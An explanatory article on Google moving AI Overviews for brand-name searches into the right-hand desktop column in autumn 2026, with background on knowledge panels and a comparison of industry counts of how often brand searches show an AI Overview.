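# Google's AI Overviews on brand searches and their move to the right-hand column

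## Brand searches, knowledge panels and AI Overviews

At the end of October 2026, search marketers noticed that Google had rearranged its desktop results for many company names. An AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI model writes with links to its sources, had replaced the box of facts about the company in the right-hand column. *Google AI Overviews For Brands Move To Right Column* (Schwartz, 2026), published on 2 November on the trade site Search Engine Roundtable, includes screenshots of the results for Apple, Zillow and Coke.

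A day later, Rijo (2026) described the same three brands in *Google moves AI Overviews for brand searches out of the main results*. The new position lasted at least into December, when Schwartz (2026) wrote in *Google AI Overviews For Brands & Its Reputation Management Issue* that the summaries for brand names "almost always show up on the right side".

### The page before AI Overviews

On a desktop computer, Google's results page has a main column on the left and a second column on the right. Before 2024, a search for a large company's name filled both columns in a fairly predictable way.

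Any ads appeared first in the main column. Google labels ads and keeps them in separate slots. Writing as Google's vice president for Search, Reid (2024) promised in *Generative AI in Search* that this would continue once AI Overviews arrived. The organic, or unpaid, results came next, usually starting with the brand's own site.

Google calls an ordinary organic result a "text result" in its illustrated guide to the parts of the page. It shows the site's name and address, a title that works as the link, and a short description known as a snippet. Under a company's own result, Google often added sitelinks, which are links to other pages on the same site, such as a shop's store finder or returns page. They saved a step for someone who wanted to log in or track a parcel. Google picks sitelinks automatically from the way a site's pages link to one another, and shows them only when it expects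 them to help. The company can't choose them, but clear page titles and sensible internal links improve the selection.

Pages from other sites appeared further down, often with a group of related questions. The company and Google more or less shared the top of the page. The company's own site appeared on the left, described largely in words from its own pages, while the knowledge panel in the right-hand column gave Google's account of the company.

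### Knowledge panels and the Knowledge Graph

A knowledge panel is a box of facts about a person, place, organisation or thing. Google's systems generate the panels automatically and update them as information on the web changes, according to its help page *About knowledge panels*. The contents vary with the subject, but a Google blog post lists the typical ones: a title and short summary, a longer description, pictures, key facts, and links to official websites and social media profiles. For a company, the key facts include its founders, headquarters and chief executive. Some subjects have their own fields, such as songs for a musician or a roster for a sports team.

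The facts come from the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of entities (anything the database has an entry for) and the facts that connect them. *Google Revamps Search, Creates Knowledge Graph* (Burt, 2012) dates the start of the rollout to 16 May 2012, and the first people to see it were searching in English in the United States.

Google built the database so that search could do more than match words. *Introducing the Knowledge Graph*, the launch post, used the slogan "things, not strings" and gave the example of "taj mahal". Older search engines looked for those two words on web pages, though a person might mean a monument, a Grammy-winning musician, a casino in Atlantic City or the nearest Indian restaurant. With an entry for each of these, Google could ask which one the searcher meant and then show facts about that one alone.

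The database also links its entries to each other. Marie Curie and her husband Pierre each have an entry, and the database records their marriage and the Nobel Prizes in the family. This makes it a graph in the mathematical sense, a set of points with links between them.

Google chose the facts for a panel's summary by looking at what people had searched for in aggregate. People who look up Charles Dickens want to know about his books, while those who look up Frank Lloyd Wright, who also wrote books, mostly ask about his buildings. Google wanted to answer the next question before anyone typed it, and by its own count at launch, the information it showed for Tom Cruise answered 37 percent of the follow-up searches about him. Panels were therefore meant from the beginning to save people some searching, and presumably some clicking as well.

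At launch, the Knowledge Graph held more than 500 million objects and 3.5 billion facts and relationships. Google put the figures at five billion entities and 500 billion facts in its later blog post on the panels. The early public sources included Wikipedia, the CIA World Factbook and Freebase, an open database of structured facts. Google also licenses data such as sports scores, stock prices and weather forecasts, and gets some facts directly from the people and organisations they concern. A company can "claim" its panel by proving to Google that it is the subject, and can then suggest changes.

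A Business Profile looks similar to a knowledge panel, but it is for a business that serves customers at a particular place or within a set area, such as a dentist or a single restaurant. The owner manages parts of the profile directly, including the opening hours and phone number, whereas the subject of a knowledge panel can only suggest changes for Google to accept or reject.

### AI Overviews

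Google launched AI Overviews to everyone in the United States on 14 May 2024, almost exactly twelve years after the Knowledge Graph. They had begun as an experiment in Search Labs, where users can try unfinished features. Reid wrote that a version of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, would produce them after being customised for Search. Hundreds of millions of people would have access within the week, Reid wrote, and Google expected to reach more than a billion by the end of the year. AI Overviews are now available in most of the world and in more than ninety languages.

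Google's current help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, describes the feature as an "AI-generated snapshot with key information and links to dig deeper". A citation is a link from an Overview to a page given as a source. Google classes AI Overviews as a core feature of Search, like knowledge panels, and users can't switch them off. Users can only choose the "Web" filter after searching, which reduces the page to text links.

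The comparison with knowledge panels holds for the off switch, but the two features work differently. A knowledge panel shows stored facts in set fields, such as the location of a company's headquarters. An AI Overview is prose written by a model, and Google tells site owners that the model draws on web pages its search system retrieves for the query. Because this prose has no set fields to fill, it may open with what the company sells, its history, or something that happened to it last month.

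A mistake in a knowledge panel is typically a wrong value in a known place, so someone can point to it and ask for a correction. An AI Overview is written in prose, which can mislead even when every statement is true, because of what the model put first or left out. Google concedes that inaccuracies in the Knowledge Graph "can occasionally happen", but it writes that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes".

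AI Overviews were also made for another sort of search. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, a guide for site owners, they help people get the gist of a complicated topic, and Google shows them only when its systems find that they add something to the ordinary results. A bare company name is hardly a complicated topic, and for some time such searches seldom produced an Overview. Stox, in *Insights From 55.8M AI Overviews Across 590M Searches*, took stock in June 2025 with data from Ahrefs, a firm that sells search statistics. Of the roughly 24.8 million US search phrases that then brought up an Overview, 97.7 percent were requests for information and 1.23 percent were attempts to reach a particular site. (A phrase can count under more than one heading.)

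This had changed by the autumn of 2026. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Showing For Many Large Brand Names*, reported on 30 September that the summaries were appearing for many large brands, in the main column and mostly below the company's own result. AI Overviews' appearance on brand searches and their move to the right-hand column were therefore separate events, which the trade press reported about a month apart.

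### What people want when they type a company's name

Three overlapping terms for searches recur in this subject. A brand-name search is a search for a brand's name alone, such as "zillow". A branded keyword is any search phrase that contains a brand's name, such as "zillow rent estimate", so every brand-name search is also a branded keyword. A navigational search is an attempt to reach a particular site, such as "yahoo mail". Whether a search is navigational depends on the person's intent, which no one can know for certain from the words typed.

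| Search | Brand-name search | Branded keyword | Navigational search |
|---|---|---|---|
| amazon | yes | yes | for almost everyone |
| walmart | yes | yes | for some people |
| yahoo mail | no | yes | yes |
| zillow rent estimate | no | yes | perhaps |
| should i invest in starbucks stock | no | yes | no |

Google defines "branded query" more broadly still. Its post *Introducing the branded queries filter in Search Console* (2025), about its reporting tool for site owners, includes misspellings such as "Gogle" and searches for products such as Gmail, even when the brand's name doesn't appear. An AI-assisted system classifies the queries, and Google warns that it will sometimes make mistakes. Figures for "branded" searches from different sources may therefore cover different things, and a figure based on Google's definition can't be used as a figure for searches of a company's name alone.

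*A taxonomy of web search* introduced the idea of a navigational search in 2002, before Google dominated the market. Broder based the idea on work done at AltaVista, an early search engine. He wrote that people make such searches to reach a site they have visited before or assume exists. His examples included "Greyhound Bus" and "compaq". Searching for the name saves people from having to remember the address.

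Broder measured how common navigational searches were in two ways. In a pop-up survey of AltaVista users between June and November 2001, 24.5 percent of the 3,190 people who gave usable replies said they wanted a specific site they already had in mind. Only about one in ten people who saw the survey answered it. He also classed 20 percent of 400 queries from the search engine's log as navational, though he called inferring intent from a query "at best an inexact science, but usually a wild guess". Both percentages are a quarter of a century old and are weak evidence about today's searches.

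Broder's observation that a navigational search usually has only one right result has held up better. Someone who types "haaretz" wants that Israeli newspaper's site. A list of Israeli newspapers that links to the site is acceptable but less desirable. By that standard, even an accurate paragraph about a company is not the right result for someone looking for its site.

Google gives much the same instruction to the people it employs to rate its results. Its guidelines call these "Website queries" and list "tiktok" and "reddit login" among them (Google, 2024). For "amazon", they allow the top rating, "Fully Meets". Raters may use it only where all or almost all users want the same specific result and would be completely satisfied by it. The next year's edition keeps that example and also allows the top rating for "cnn" (Google, 2025).

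But many company names are ambiguous as searches. The guidelines give "walmart" three reasonable meanings: the person may want to shop on the website, go to a nearby store, or learn about the company and read recent news of it. "Apple" may refer to the fruit instead of the company. Google has to serve the person who wants to learn about Walmart and the person who wants to buy a kettle there with the same page, and a box about the company is of some use only to the first.

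Google tells site owners that branded queries typically bring higher positions for the company's own pages and higher click-through rates (the share of a result's appearances that lead to a click). The people making these searches already know the company. Companies therefore have an obvious reason to care about what else appears on the page.

### Why the layout stops at the desktop

The right-hand column appears only on screens wide enough for it. When Google launched knowledge panels, most searching happened on desktop computers, where a panel could sit beside the results without displacing any of them. Most searching now happens on phones, where everything has to be stacked in one column because, as Google explains, the screen doesn't allow a side-by-side display.

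On phones, Google breaks up knowledge panels, and information from the Knowledge Graph often appears in one or more smaller panels among the other results. On a desktop, Google can move an AI Overview aside and leave the company's own link where it was, but on a phone the summary has to go above or below that link, and putting it above pushes the link down the screen. The screenshots and posts from the autumn of 2026 concern the desktop page. David McSweeney, whose X post of 31 October Schwartz quotes, wrote of "a right panel on desktop". This evidence doesn't show what most people, who were searching on their phones, saw for the same names.

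## What changed on the results page

In April 2025, Google was already putting AI-written text in the right-hand column. A search that month for Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, brought up a knowledge panel with an "Overview" section. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Knowledge Panel AI Overview With Reference Links* (2025), Google had used AI to write parts of these panels for some time. It had now added a line that read "References: Wikipedia, +3" and a "more" link that opened a longer text with the rest of the references.

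A full AI Overview appeared on the right soon afterwards, though apparently for few people. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests AI Overviews On Right Hand Side (Local?)* (2025), from 1 May, includes a screenshot posted by an X user. The article's writer couldn't reproduce the page in many browsers and sessions, and wondered whether the test covered only local searches. In September 2025, Brodie Clark found a format that combined an AI Overview with knowledge panel features and had no "AI Overview" label. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests AI Overview With Knowledge Panel* (2025) says the site couldn't reproduce that page either. So Google seems to have been testing a combined box about a year before companies got one.

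### From September to December 2026

The change affected local businesses first. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Local Knowledge Panel Now An AI Overview*, reported on 17 September that the panel for a local business now had the words "AI Overview" at the top and a "Show more" button that opened a chat similar to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Ben Fisher had posted a mobile example on LinkedIn, and this time Schwartz could reproduce it.

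A week later, on 24 September, Schwartz (2026) reported a similar change for hotels in *Google Testing Hotel AI Overviews On Side Panel*. Lluc Penycate had posted desktop and phone screenshots of an AI Overview below a hotel's knowledge panel, which put it at the bottom right on desktop. Schwartz still saw hotel overviews in their usual place at the top of the page. He called the change a test and thought it might be related to the one in local panels. The hotel's summary and knowledge panel were separate, whereas the later layout for companies combined them in one box.

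AI Overviews then spread to searches for the names of large companies within days. DemandSphere's *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026), based on the firm's daily tracking of results pages, dates the jump to 27 September. The search marketer Chris Long posted about it on X, and Schwartz wrote it up on 30 September after trying several names himself. He found summaries for almost every large brand except Google and news publications. He wrote in his headline that the summaries had "returned" because Long had noticed the same thing about two years earlier, when Google showed AI Overviews for far fewer searches.

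At that point the summaries were still in the main column, and nobody recorded the day they moved. The first known report is David McSweeney's post on X of 31 October. "Unless I missed it previously", he wrote, Google had changed the layout for branded searches. The move therefore probably happened in October, but it may have begun for some people weeks before anyone mentioned it.

Long posted about the new layout a couple of days after McSweeney, and Schwartz published his report on 2 November. He wrote that Google had moved the summaries for "many" brand-related keywords. On 2 December he wrote "almost always", which suggests that exceptions had become rare. He gave no count, so this is an impression from looking at a great many results pages, not a measurement.

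### The page for "apple", before and after

Apple is the only company for which Schwartz published a screenshot in both September and November. Rijo went through the two pages in detail.

In the November version, the main column opens with a link to apple.com, followed by sitelinks to the iPhone, iPad, Store, Newsroom and Watch pages. The right-hand column has a panel labeled "AI Overview".

The upper part of this panel looks like a shop listing. It shows the company's name, a rating of 4.6 from 12,000 reviews, a "Top Quality Store" badge and product images. It also lists free delivery on most purchases, free returns within 14 days, and several ways to pay, including PayPal. A button leads to www.apple.com, so each column of the page has a link to Apple's site.

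The generated text comes below all this. The reader first sees the start of one sentence, which introduces Apple as "a multinational technology company" headquartered in Cupertino, California, and breaks off as it gets to the products. A "Show more" button opens the rest. Rows of facts follow, with a customer service number and the names of the founders, Steve Jobs, Steve Wozniak and Ronald Wayne.

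The September version was mostly prose and appeared in the main column. It began in nearly the same way, describing "a major American technology company" in Cupertino and citing Wikipedia. A "Company Overview" section gave the founding year as 1976 and named John Ternus as chief executive, citing Bloomberg.

| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the AI Overview | main column | right-hand column |
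| Generated text on view | an introduction and a "Company Overview" section | the start of one sentence, then "Show more" |
| Facts on view | founding year, chief executive | customer service number, founders |
| Shop details | none in Rijo's account | rating, badge, delivery, returns, payment |

Someone who doesn't press "Show more" now sees much less AI-written text about Apple than in September. The founding year and the chief executive may well still appear in the expanded text, but they no longer appear by default.

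The "AI Overview" label is also a little misleading because it appears above all of the content, so a reader can't easily tell which parts the model wrote. The store rating and returns policy look like stored shopping data, and the founders' names are typical of a knowledge panel.

### Zillow, Coca-Cola and Google

The other November examples have the same layout, but the panel's contents vary with the subject. For "zillow", the company's site comes first in the main column, and the panel labels Zillow a "Real estate company". The fact rows mainly cover people: the founders, Rich Barton and Lloyd Frink; the two presidents, Frink and Susan Daimler; and Jeremy Wacksman, who became chief executive in August 2024. Rijo mentions no delivery terms or store ratings, which makes sense since Zillow doesn't ship goods to customers.

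The panel for "coca cola" is about the drink. Its category is "Carbonated soft drinks", and the text describes how the pharmacist John Stith Pemberton invented it in Atlanta in 1886, with Wikipedia as the source. One fact row gives the exact date, 8 May 1886, and cites the Library of Congress's site, so citations can accompany fact rows as well as prose. The text also calls Coca-Cola "globally iconic", a phrase that would suit the company's advertising.

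In September, Schwartz noticed two exceptions among brand searches, Google's own name and news publications, which had no AI Overview. By 2 November, a search for "Google" showed one in the right-hand column, describing Google LLC as a multinational technology corporation. Schwartz's screenshots also include a panel for Search Engine Roundtable, a specialised news site. Both gaps had at least begun to close, though one trade site is weak evidence about newspapers.

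### What the new panel replaced

Long said an AI Overview now appeared where a brand's knowledge panel used to be. Schwartz agreed that Google was "essentially" replacing the panels. Rijo instead said Google had shortened the AI summary, moved it to the right-hand column and combined it with the facts and shopping details that used to be in the knowledge panel.

Rijo's description fits the Apple page better. The box called the "knowledge panel" and the separate summary in the main column are gone. But much of the panel's content remains, including the founders, the pictures and the link to the official site. The largest loss for a company may be the panel's short fixed description, since a model now writes that text.

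Google may also have had new tools for building such a box. Southern (2026) reported on 19 August, in *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews*, that Google's "generative UI", which builds custom visual layouts and interactive tools, had started to reach AI Overviews. Generative UI could explain why Apple's panel looks like a shop and Coca-Cola's like an encyclopedia entry, but so could the older practice of giving knowledge panels different fields for different kinds of subject. Nobody has publicly connected generative UI with the brand layout.

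Not every brand search got the new panel. McSweeney wrote that the summaries were "generally" on the right but "in some cases further down the page", and added that he was "seeing some other variations too". He didn't name the brands. The summaries further down may have been on pages that Google hadn't yet changed, or part of a second design that it was comparing with the first. Schwartz's "almost always" in December is consistent with a few of them remaining.

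### Whether brands got first place back

A caption in Rijo's article refers to Google "handing Apple and Zillow sites the top spot". Whether that is accurate depends on where the AI Overviews appeared before. Rijo wrote that the one for Apple had been at the top of the main column, directly under the search box.

That is almost certainly a mistake. Schwartz had first published the "before" picture in his November report on 30 September, in a group he introduced with "I scrolled down in all these examples". The group also included Reddit, Amazon, Samsung, Motorola, Yahoo and Poland Spring, and he called them all "mid-page examples". He singled out Adobe as the brand with its summary at the top. Google's search box normally stays at the top of the window as the page scrolls, so a screenshot from the middle of a page can easily be mistaken for one of the top. Schwartz may have added to the confusion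 in November by writing that the summaries had previously appeared "at the top or middle" of the results without saying which applied to Apple.

The correction removes most of the support for the claim that the move restored brands to first place. In September, Schwartz found that most summaries appeared below the company's own result. Apple's link hadn't lost first place to the summary, so the move couldn't have restored it. His September examples don't include Zillow, so they don't show whether its site had lost the top spot. The claim would be true of a brand like Adobe if its summary also moved, but the November examples don't include Adobe.

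The space the summary left in the main column went mainly to the results below it, which now come sooner after the company's own link. These results may belong to the company or to anyone else with a page about it.

The move probably made the summary easier to notice. Schwartz had to scroll down to capture Apple's in September, but in November the panel began next to the company's own link. The generated text is lower in the panel and shorter at first sight, which partly offsets this change. The old position, halfway down the main column, had advantages for a company that would rather people didn't read Google's summary at all. Screenshots can't show whether the new position changes how many people click on the company's link.

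### What Google has and hasn't explained

Rijo found no announcement, help page update or statement from a Google representative about the move, and noted that Google hadn't said whether the layout was a test or permanent.

*Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reported on 24 November that a new Google document on attribution and factuality explains how the company selects the links in AI Overviews. Link selection is a separate matter from where the box appears. The same day, *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI* (Schwartz, 2026) covered an interview in which Reid said that "people don't want purely AI, they want AI and the web". She was talking about search in general, so it would be a stretch to treat her remark as the reason for the brand layout, although a page with links on the left and an AI summary on the right would fit her view.

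A more specific guess is that Google wanted to keep the main column clear for people who type a company's name to reach its site, and to put the summary in the right-hand column for people who want to read about the company. This guess fits the instructions Google gives its raters.

The evidence suggests this is more than a small test. When Google tried a right-hand AI Overview in May 2025, Search Engine Roundtable couldn't get it to appear. In November 2026, McSweeney and Long both noticed the new layout within a few days, and Schwartz had examples for five names. A month later, he was still describing it as the normal arrangement. The layout may not be permanent, though, because Google can run long tests and reverse a change after months.

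Details of the design may not last either, because Google kept adjusting AI Overviews through November. In *Google tests sticky citations in desktop AI Overviews*, Patel (2026) described a desktop test in which the citations stay on screen as the user scrolls and a new line separates the summary from the other results. In *Google Testing New Loading Interfaces For AI Overviews & AI Mode*, Schwartz (2026) reported that at the end of November Google was testing new animations shown before a summary appears. Neither test was specific to brands.

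It is also unclear whether the layout appears in other countries or on phones. All the examples in Schwartz's November report come from results set to the United States, as Rijo pointed out, and none show the layout on a phone. A phone version for companies is plausible, though, because the September changes to local panels and hotels did reach phones.

### First reactions

McSweeney wrote of the new layout, "Assuming it is a change, it's a good one." Long expressed surprise ("Whoa") but gave no opinion in the post.

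Schwartz thought AI Overviews worked "much better" in the right-hand column than in the main results. This matches what he had written in September, when he minded a summary in the middle of the page less than one above the company's own link. But he didn't trust AI to write about a brand as well as the brand's own website would.

When he tried the new local panel on his own company in September, most of the description was correct, but the part about its niche services was out of date. He attributed this to not having updated the company's website for a long time. Even so, he wrote, "I am not sure I want AI describing my business, when I can."

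## How often a brand search shows an AI Overview

Schwartz's unease matters only to companies whose names bring up an AI Overview. By late October 2026, search marketers and the firms that serve them had published four figures for how often this happens: 63, 82.5, 83 and 93 percent. All four may be correct, because they are based on different searches. They predate the first report of the move to the right-hand column, so they measure how common the summaries were, not where they later appeared on the page.

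### The two samples behind the Ahrefs figures

Ryan Law of Ahrefs published the 63 and 83 figures on 2 October 2026 under the headline "AI Overviews Currently Appear for 83% of Branded Searches". In *ブランド検索の83%にAIによる概要、Ahrefs調査は米国・デスクトップ*, 日高 (Hidaka, 2026) quotes Law's post at length for Japanese marketers and warns them not to mix its two samples.

The larger sample consists of 232.8 million crawls of US desktop results pages between July and September 2026. A crawl is one automated visit that records what is on the page. About 92.5 million of the crawls were for branded keywords and 140.2 million for other phrases. Law reported the share of crawls with an AI Overview as a monthly average.

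| Month in 2026 | Branded keywords | Non-branded keywords | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 61.3% | 73.5% | 12.2 |
| August | 65.1% | 74.7% | 9.6 |
| September | 73.3% | 78.3% | 5.0 |

The 83 percent in the headline is the value for a single day, 82.91 percent on 29 September, so it isn't in the table. The September average was almost ten points lower. Law's headline also omits that the sample is American and desktop only, and 日高 expected people to quote the number without mentioning those limits.

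According to 日高, Law's post also leaves out how Ahrefs decided which keywords were branded, whether the crawler was logged in, and where in the United States it was searching from. The definition of a branded keyword could matter a good deal, because a firm with a narrower definition than Google's would get a different rate from the same pages.

For the second sample, Law searched for the name alone of each of the 100 companies in *Best Global Brands 2025*, a ranking by the consultancy Interbrand, once a week, fourteen times in all. An AI Overview appeared in 5 of the 98 usable results on 1 July and in 63 of 100 on 30 September.

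The two samples show that most of the summer's growth in AI Overviews came from searches for a brand's name alone. At the start of July, Google already showed an AI Overview for about six in ten searches that included a brand's name in a longer phrase, such as "zillow rent estimate", which is in effect a question. It almost never showed one for the name of a very large company on its own, such as "zillow".

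### SE Ranking, DemandSphere and Chris Long

SE Ranking, another firm that sells search-tracking software, published the largest count of searches for a brand name alone. Deda (2026), in *AI Overviews Appear on 82.5% of US Brand Searches [Study]*, reports that the firm checked 1,000 US brand names three times each and found an AI Overview for 827, 827 and 820 of them, an average of 82.5 percent.

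Results were mostly consistent when the same names were searched repeatedly. An AI Overview appeared in at least one of the three runs for 870 names and in all three for 756. The other 130 names never had one. The totals imply that, of the 114 names with mixed results, 92 had a summary in two runs and 22 in only one. In a typical run, about 175 names showed no AI Overview, but roughly a quarter of those had one in another run. A marketer who looks up a company once and sees no AI Overview therefore can't be sure that customers don't see one.

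SE Ranking also ran a count in Germany, where the rate was only 40.4 percent, and the gap between the German and American rates varied by industry. The American figures therefore don't apply to other countries. For Japan, 日高 found no published rate in the primary sources and advised brands to keep their own records of searches in Japanese and on phones.

DemandSphere tracks its branded keywords daily, so its data show the timing in the most detail. The share of those keywords with an AI Overview stayed near 27 percent for most of September, reached 90.5 percent on the 27th and then remained above 80 percent.

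Law's averages show no such jump. If his branded rate was about 83 percent for the last four days of September, it must have averaged about 72 percent for the rest of the month to produce 73.3 percent overall. So one firm recorded a rate of about 72 percent and the other 27 percent during the same weeks, for what both call branded keywords. The most likely explanation is that DemandSphere's list contains far more bare names, though a different mix of industries could also produce a gap. A rate for "branded keywords" is hard to interpret without some idea of what the keywords were.

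Chris Long searched for 100 brands, which Deda describes as enterprise brands, and found an AI Overview for 93. His post on X named Reddit, Salesforce, Amazon and Adobe. Schwartz cautioned that this was "only about 100 brands", though his own spot checks agreed with Long's result.

| Count | What was looked up | Date | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law's panel | 100 names from Interbrand's list | 30 September | 63% |
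| Law's crawls | branded keywords of every kind | 29 September | 82.91% |
| Law's crawls | branded keywords of every kind | September average | 73.3% |
| DemandSphere | branded keywords, tracked daily | most of September | about 27% |
| DemandSphere | branded keywords, tracked daily | 27 September | 90.5% |
| Long | 100 names of enterprise brands | reported 30 September | 93% |
| Deda, for SE Ranking | 1,000 US brand names, three checks each | published 22 October | 82.5% |

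### Why the percentages differ

Law's two figures differ because they cover different kinds of search. He recorded them a day apart in the same country, but the figure of 63 of the top 100 brands covers searches for the bare name, while the 83 percent covers every phrase that contains a brand. A statement that AI Overviews appear "on 83 percent of brand searches, or 63 of the top 100 brands" therefore combines two different measurements.

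That can't explain why bare names gave 63 percent on Law's list, 82.5 on SE Ranking's and 93 on Long's. The choice of brands probably matters most. SE Ranking found an AI Overview for 85.2 percent of names with fewer than 50,000 US searches, but for only 63.3 percent of names with more than a million. Interbrand ranks the world's most valuable brands, and many of them must be in the second group. Law's 63 percent is therefore within the range one would expect for his list, somewhere in the sixties or seventies. The close match with 63.3 is partly luck, since not every company on the list draws a million US searches.

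Deda's figures don't show why the most searched names have fewer summaries. One plausible reason is that nearly everyone who types "amazon" wants to go to Amazon, so a summary adds little. Someone who searches for a less famous name may have only just heard of the company, so a summary may be more useful.

Long's figure of 93 is harder to explain, because his list also included some very large brands. It may have had more software companies and fewer of the carmakers, banks and fashion houses that Interbrand ranks. The number of news publishers on a list would also affect the result, since searches for their names showed no AI Overview at the time.

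The 63, 83 and 93 percent figures all date from the last days of September, so growth over the autumn can't explain the differences between them. It could explain part of the gap between these figures and SE Ranking's if Google continued to add summaries in October. Timing matters much more within a single series. Law's panel went from 5 percent to 63 percent in thirteen weeks, and DemandSphere's rate more than tripled within days.

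All of these percentages are shares of names, phrases or page visits, not of the searches people make. In SE Ranking's sample, a name with two million searches counts the same as one with two thousand. The most-searched names show summaries less often, so the share of brand-name searches that bring one up is probably lower than 82.5 percent.

Suppose, for example, that there are 90 small brands with 20,000 searches each and 10 large ones with two million each, and that SE Ranking's two rates apply. About 83 percent of the brand names would then show an AI Overview, but only about 65 percent of the searches would, because the ten large brands account for more than nine-tenths of the searches. Nobody has published a count weighted by search volume.

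### The margin of error on 63 in 100

If Law had drawn his 100 brands at random from a much larger set, the usual formula would give the uncertainty. The 95 percent margin for a share *p* in a sample of *n* is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37 / 100) ≈ 0.095

or about nine and a half points either way. The range runs from 53.5 to 72.5 percent. SE Ranking's 82.5 percent is well outside it, as is Long's 93, which is another reason to think that the lists really do differ and that chance alone didn't produce the gap. For SE Ranking's 1,000 names, the same formula gives a margin of about 2.4 points.

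But Law took his 100 brands from a published ranking of the most valuable brands instead of drawing them at random, so the margin of error is only a rough guide. No margin is needed to describe those 100 brands, because 63 is the full count for that day. The margin is too small for companies in general, because the formula accounts for chance in a random draw but not for a list that leaves out almost every company. Adding the next 900 most valuable brands would shrink the margin to about three points without making the list any more typical.

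The count for the 100 brands is also slightly uncertain, because the same search doesn't always show a summary. If these names behaved like SE Ranking's, about eleven of them would show a summary on only some checks, and a second count on the same day would usually come within about five of the first. The real variation may be larger, because SE Ranking found that the most searched names were the least consistent. Even so, the rise from 5 to 63 is far too big to be explained by this variation or by chance.

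### A disagreement about position

Law also recorded each summary's position on the page. Of the 63 summaries on 30 September, 48 (76.2 percent) were in first position. The average position was 1.49, so the other 15 averaged about third place.

This is hard to reconcile with the examples Schwartz published the same day, in which only Adobe's summary appeared at the top. Both men were looking at large brands on American results pages, so a slightly different choice of brands can't explain so large a difference.

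Law and Schwartz may have meant different things by "position". Tracking software turns a page of ads, links, boxes and panels into a numbered list, and the numbers don't always match the order a person sees from top to bottom. Google may also have been showing several layouts at once, as it often does early in a change. Law's figures and Schwartz's screenshots aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

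How often brand searches showed an AI Overview affects how much the later move helped companies. For Apple, Schwartz's screenshot is still the better evidence. But if Law's count is taken at face value, Google's summary came before the company's own site for almost half of the brands on Interbrand's list at the end of September. Moving those summaries to the side would have returned many companies to the top of the main column. The claim that brands regained first place is therefore weak for Apple and undecided for most of the others.

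### From one brand name in 2024 to most of them in 2026

In 2024, an AI Overview on a search for a company's name was rare enough to make news. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews For Branded & Navigational Queries???* (2024) reports that Victor Pan, who worked at the software company HubSpot, saw one for the search "hubspot". The article's writer then tried dozens of other brands, including Salesforce, Zendesk, Zoho and Semrush, and found no AI Overviews. He thought HubSpot's was an outlier and perhaps a bug.

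Schwartz later credited Long with the discovery, but the 2024 article names Pan. The word "return" in Schwartz's 2026 headline also overstates the earlier episode. Salesforce had no summary in 2024 but was one of Long's examples in 2026.

An update to the 2024 article reports that Mark Traphagen of seoClarity, another search-data firm, checked the firm's records for a list of brands. He found no summary for any of the names alone, but did find summaries for longer searches that included those names. The same distinction later separated Law's two samples.

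A year later, Ahrefs' *What Triggers AI Overviews?* (2025) covered a much larger sample of 146 million desktop results pages from September 2025, of which 20.5 percent had an AI Overview. The rate was 13.1 percent for branded keywords and 24.9 percent for the rest. AI Overviews appeared for 9.5 percent of one-word searches and 46.4 percent of those with seven or more words. Most company names are one or two words long, so searches for them were among the least likely to show one.

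Compared with Law's figures, the branded rate rose from 13.1 percent in September 2025 to 73.3 percent in September 2026, and the non-branded rate rose from 24.9 to 78.3 percent. The comparison is loose because the earlier study counted pages in a database, the later one counted crawls over three months, and Ahrefs may have changed how it sorts keywords in between. Even with a generous allowance for these differences, the increase would still be very large.

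Brand searches were one part of a wider expansion. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews now hit 88% of tracked commercial keywords, Semrush finds*, reported in October that the share of review keywords with an AI Overview had risen from 30.14 to 89.04 percent in twelve months. Google seems to have extended AI Overviews to almost every kind of search during 2026, with brand searches starting late but catching up within weeks.

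#### What the navigational figures measure

Another figure often cited as evidence of growth on brand searches comes from Semrush (2025). In a study of more than ten million keywords, the firm reported a rise for navigational queries from 0.84 percent in October 2024 to 10.33 percent in October 2025. It described this as growth in the number of navigational searches that trigger an AI Overview, and as "a signal that even branded traffic is at risk".

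Semrush's figure of 10.33 percent for navigational searches in October 2025 is almost certainly their share of all searches that showed an AI Overview, not the percentage of navigational searches that showed one. Semrush also gave 57.1 percent for informational searches, 18.57 for commercial ones (made while comparing products) and 13.94 for transactional ones (made in order to buy or do something). The four figures add up to 99.94 percent, and separate rates would come that close to 100 only by coincidence. The navigational share can't be converted into a rate without knowing how many navigational searches Semrush looked at altogether.

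Ahrefs's *What Triggers AI Overviews?* reports that 0.09 percent of navigational keywords triggered an AI Overview in September 2025, but that figure has a misplaced decimal. The table beside the text lists 26,413 out of 2,909,989 keywords, which is 0.9 percent. At either rate, navigational searches almost never showed an AI Overview at that time.

The two firms also disagree about what share of the searches with an AI Overview are navigational. The share was 0.1 percent in Ahrefs' data for September 2025 and 10.33 percent in Semrush's for October. It could not really have changed that much in a month. Ahrefs allows a keyword to have several intents at once, while Semrush's totals suggest that each keyword gets only one, and the firms presumably have different rules for guessing intent. Ahrefs' own figure also varied, from 1.23 percent in June to 0.1 percent in September. Broder remarked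 that reading intent from a query is usually "a wild guess", and this seems to be true for software as well. The navigational figures support the general upward trend, but the counts of bare names are much better evidence of its size.

In Semrush's data, the share of all keywords with an AI Overview rose from 6.49 percent in January 2025 to 24.61 percent in July, then fell by more than a third to 15.69 percent by November. The rates from the autumn of 2026 could drop in the same way, and a company that planned around 63 or 83 percent would have no warning.

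### Who publishes the counts

Ahrefs, SE Ranking, Semrush, DemandSphere and seoClarity all sell tools for tracking search results. Deda's article ends by advising readers to check how their brand is described in the summaries, report on them and do the same in each market. This is reasonable advice, but DemandSphere lists AI Overview monitoring among its own services. The agency behind 日高's article also sells help with AI search, including to foreign brands entering Japan.

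These firms have a reason to prefer alarming numbers, but it is more likely to affect what they emphasise than what they count. It is easy to check whether a page has an AI Overview, and customers with the same data would soon notice if a firm invented its figures. Law had three legitimate numbers for September and put the highest in his headline. Semrush chose the most worrying interpretation of its navigational share.

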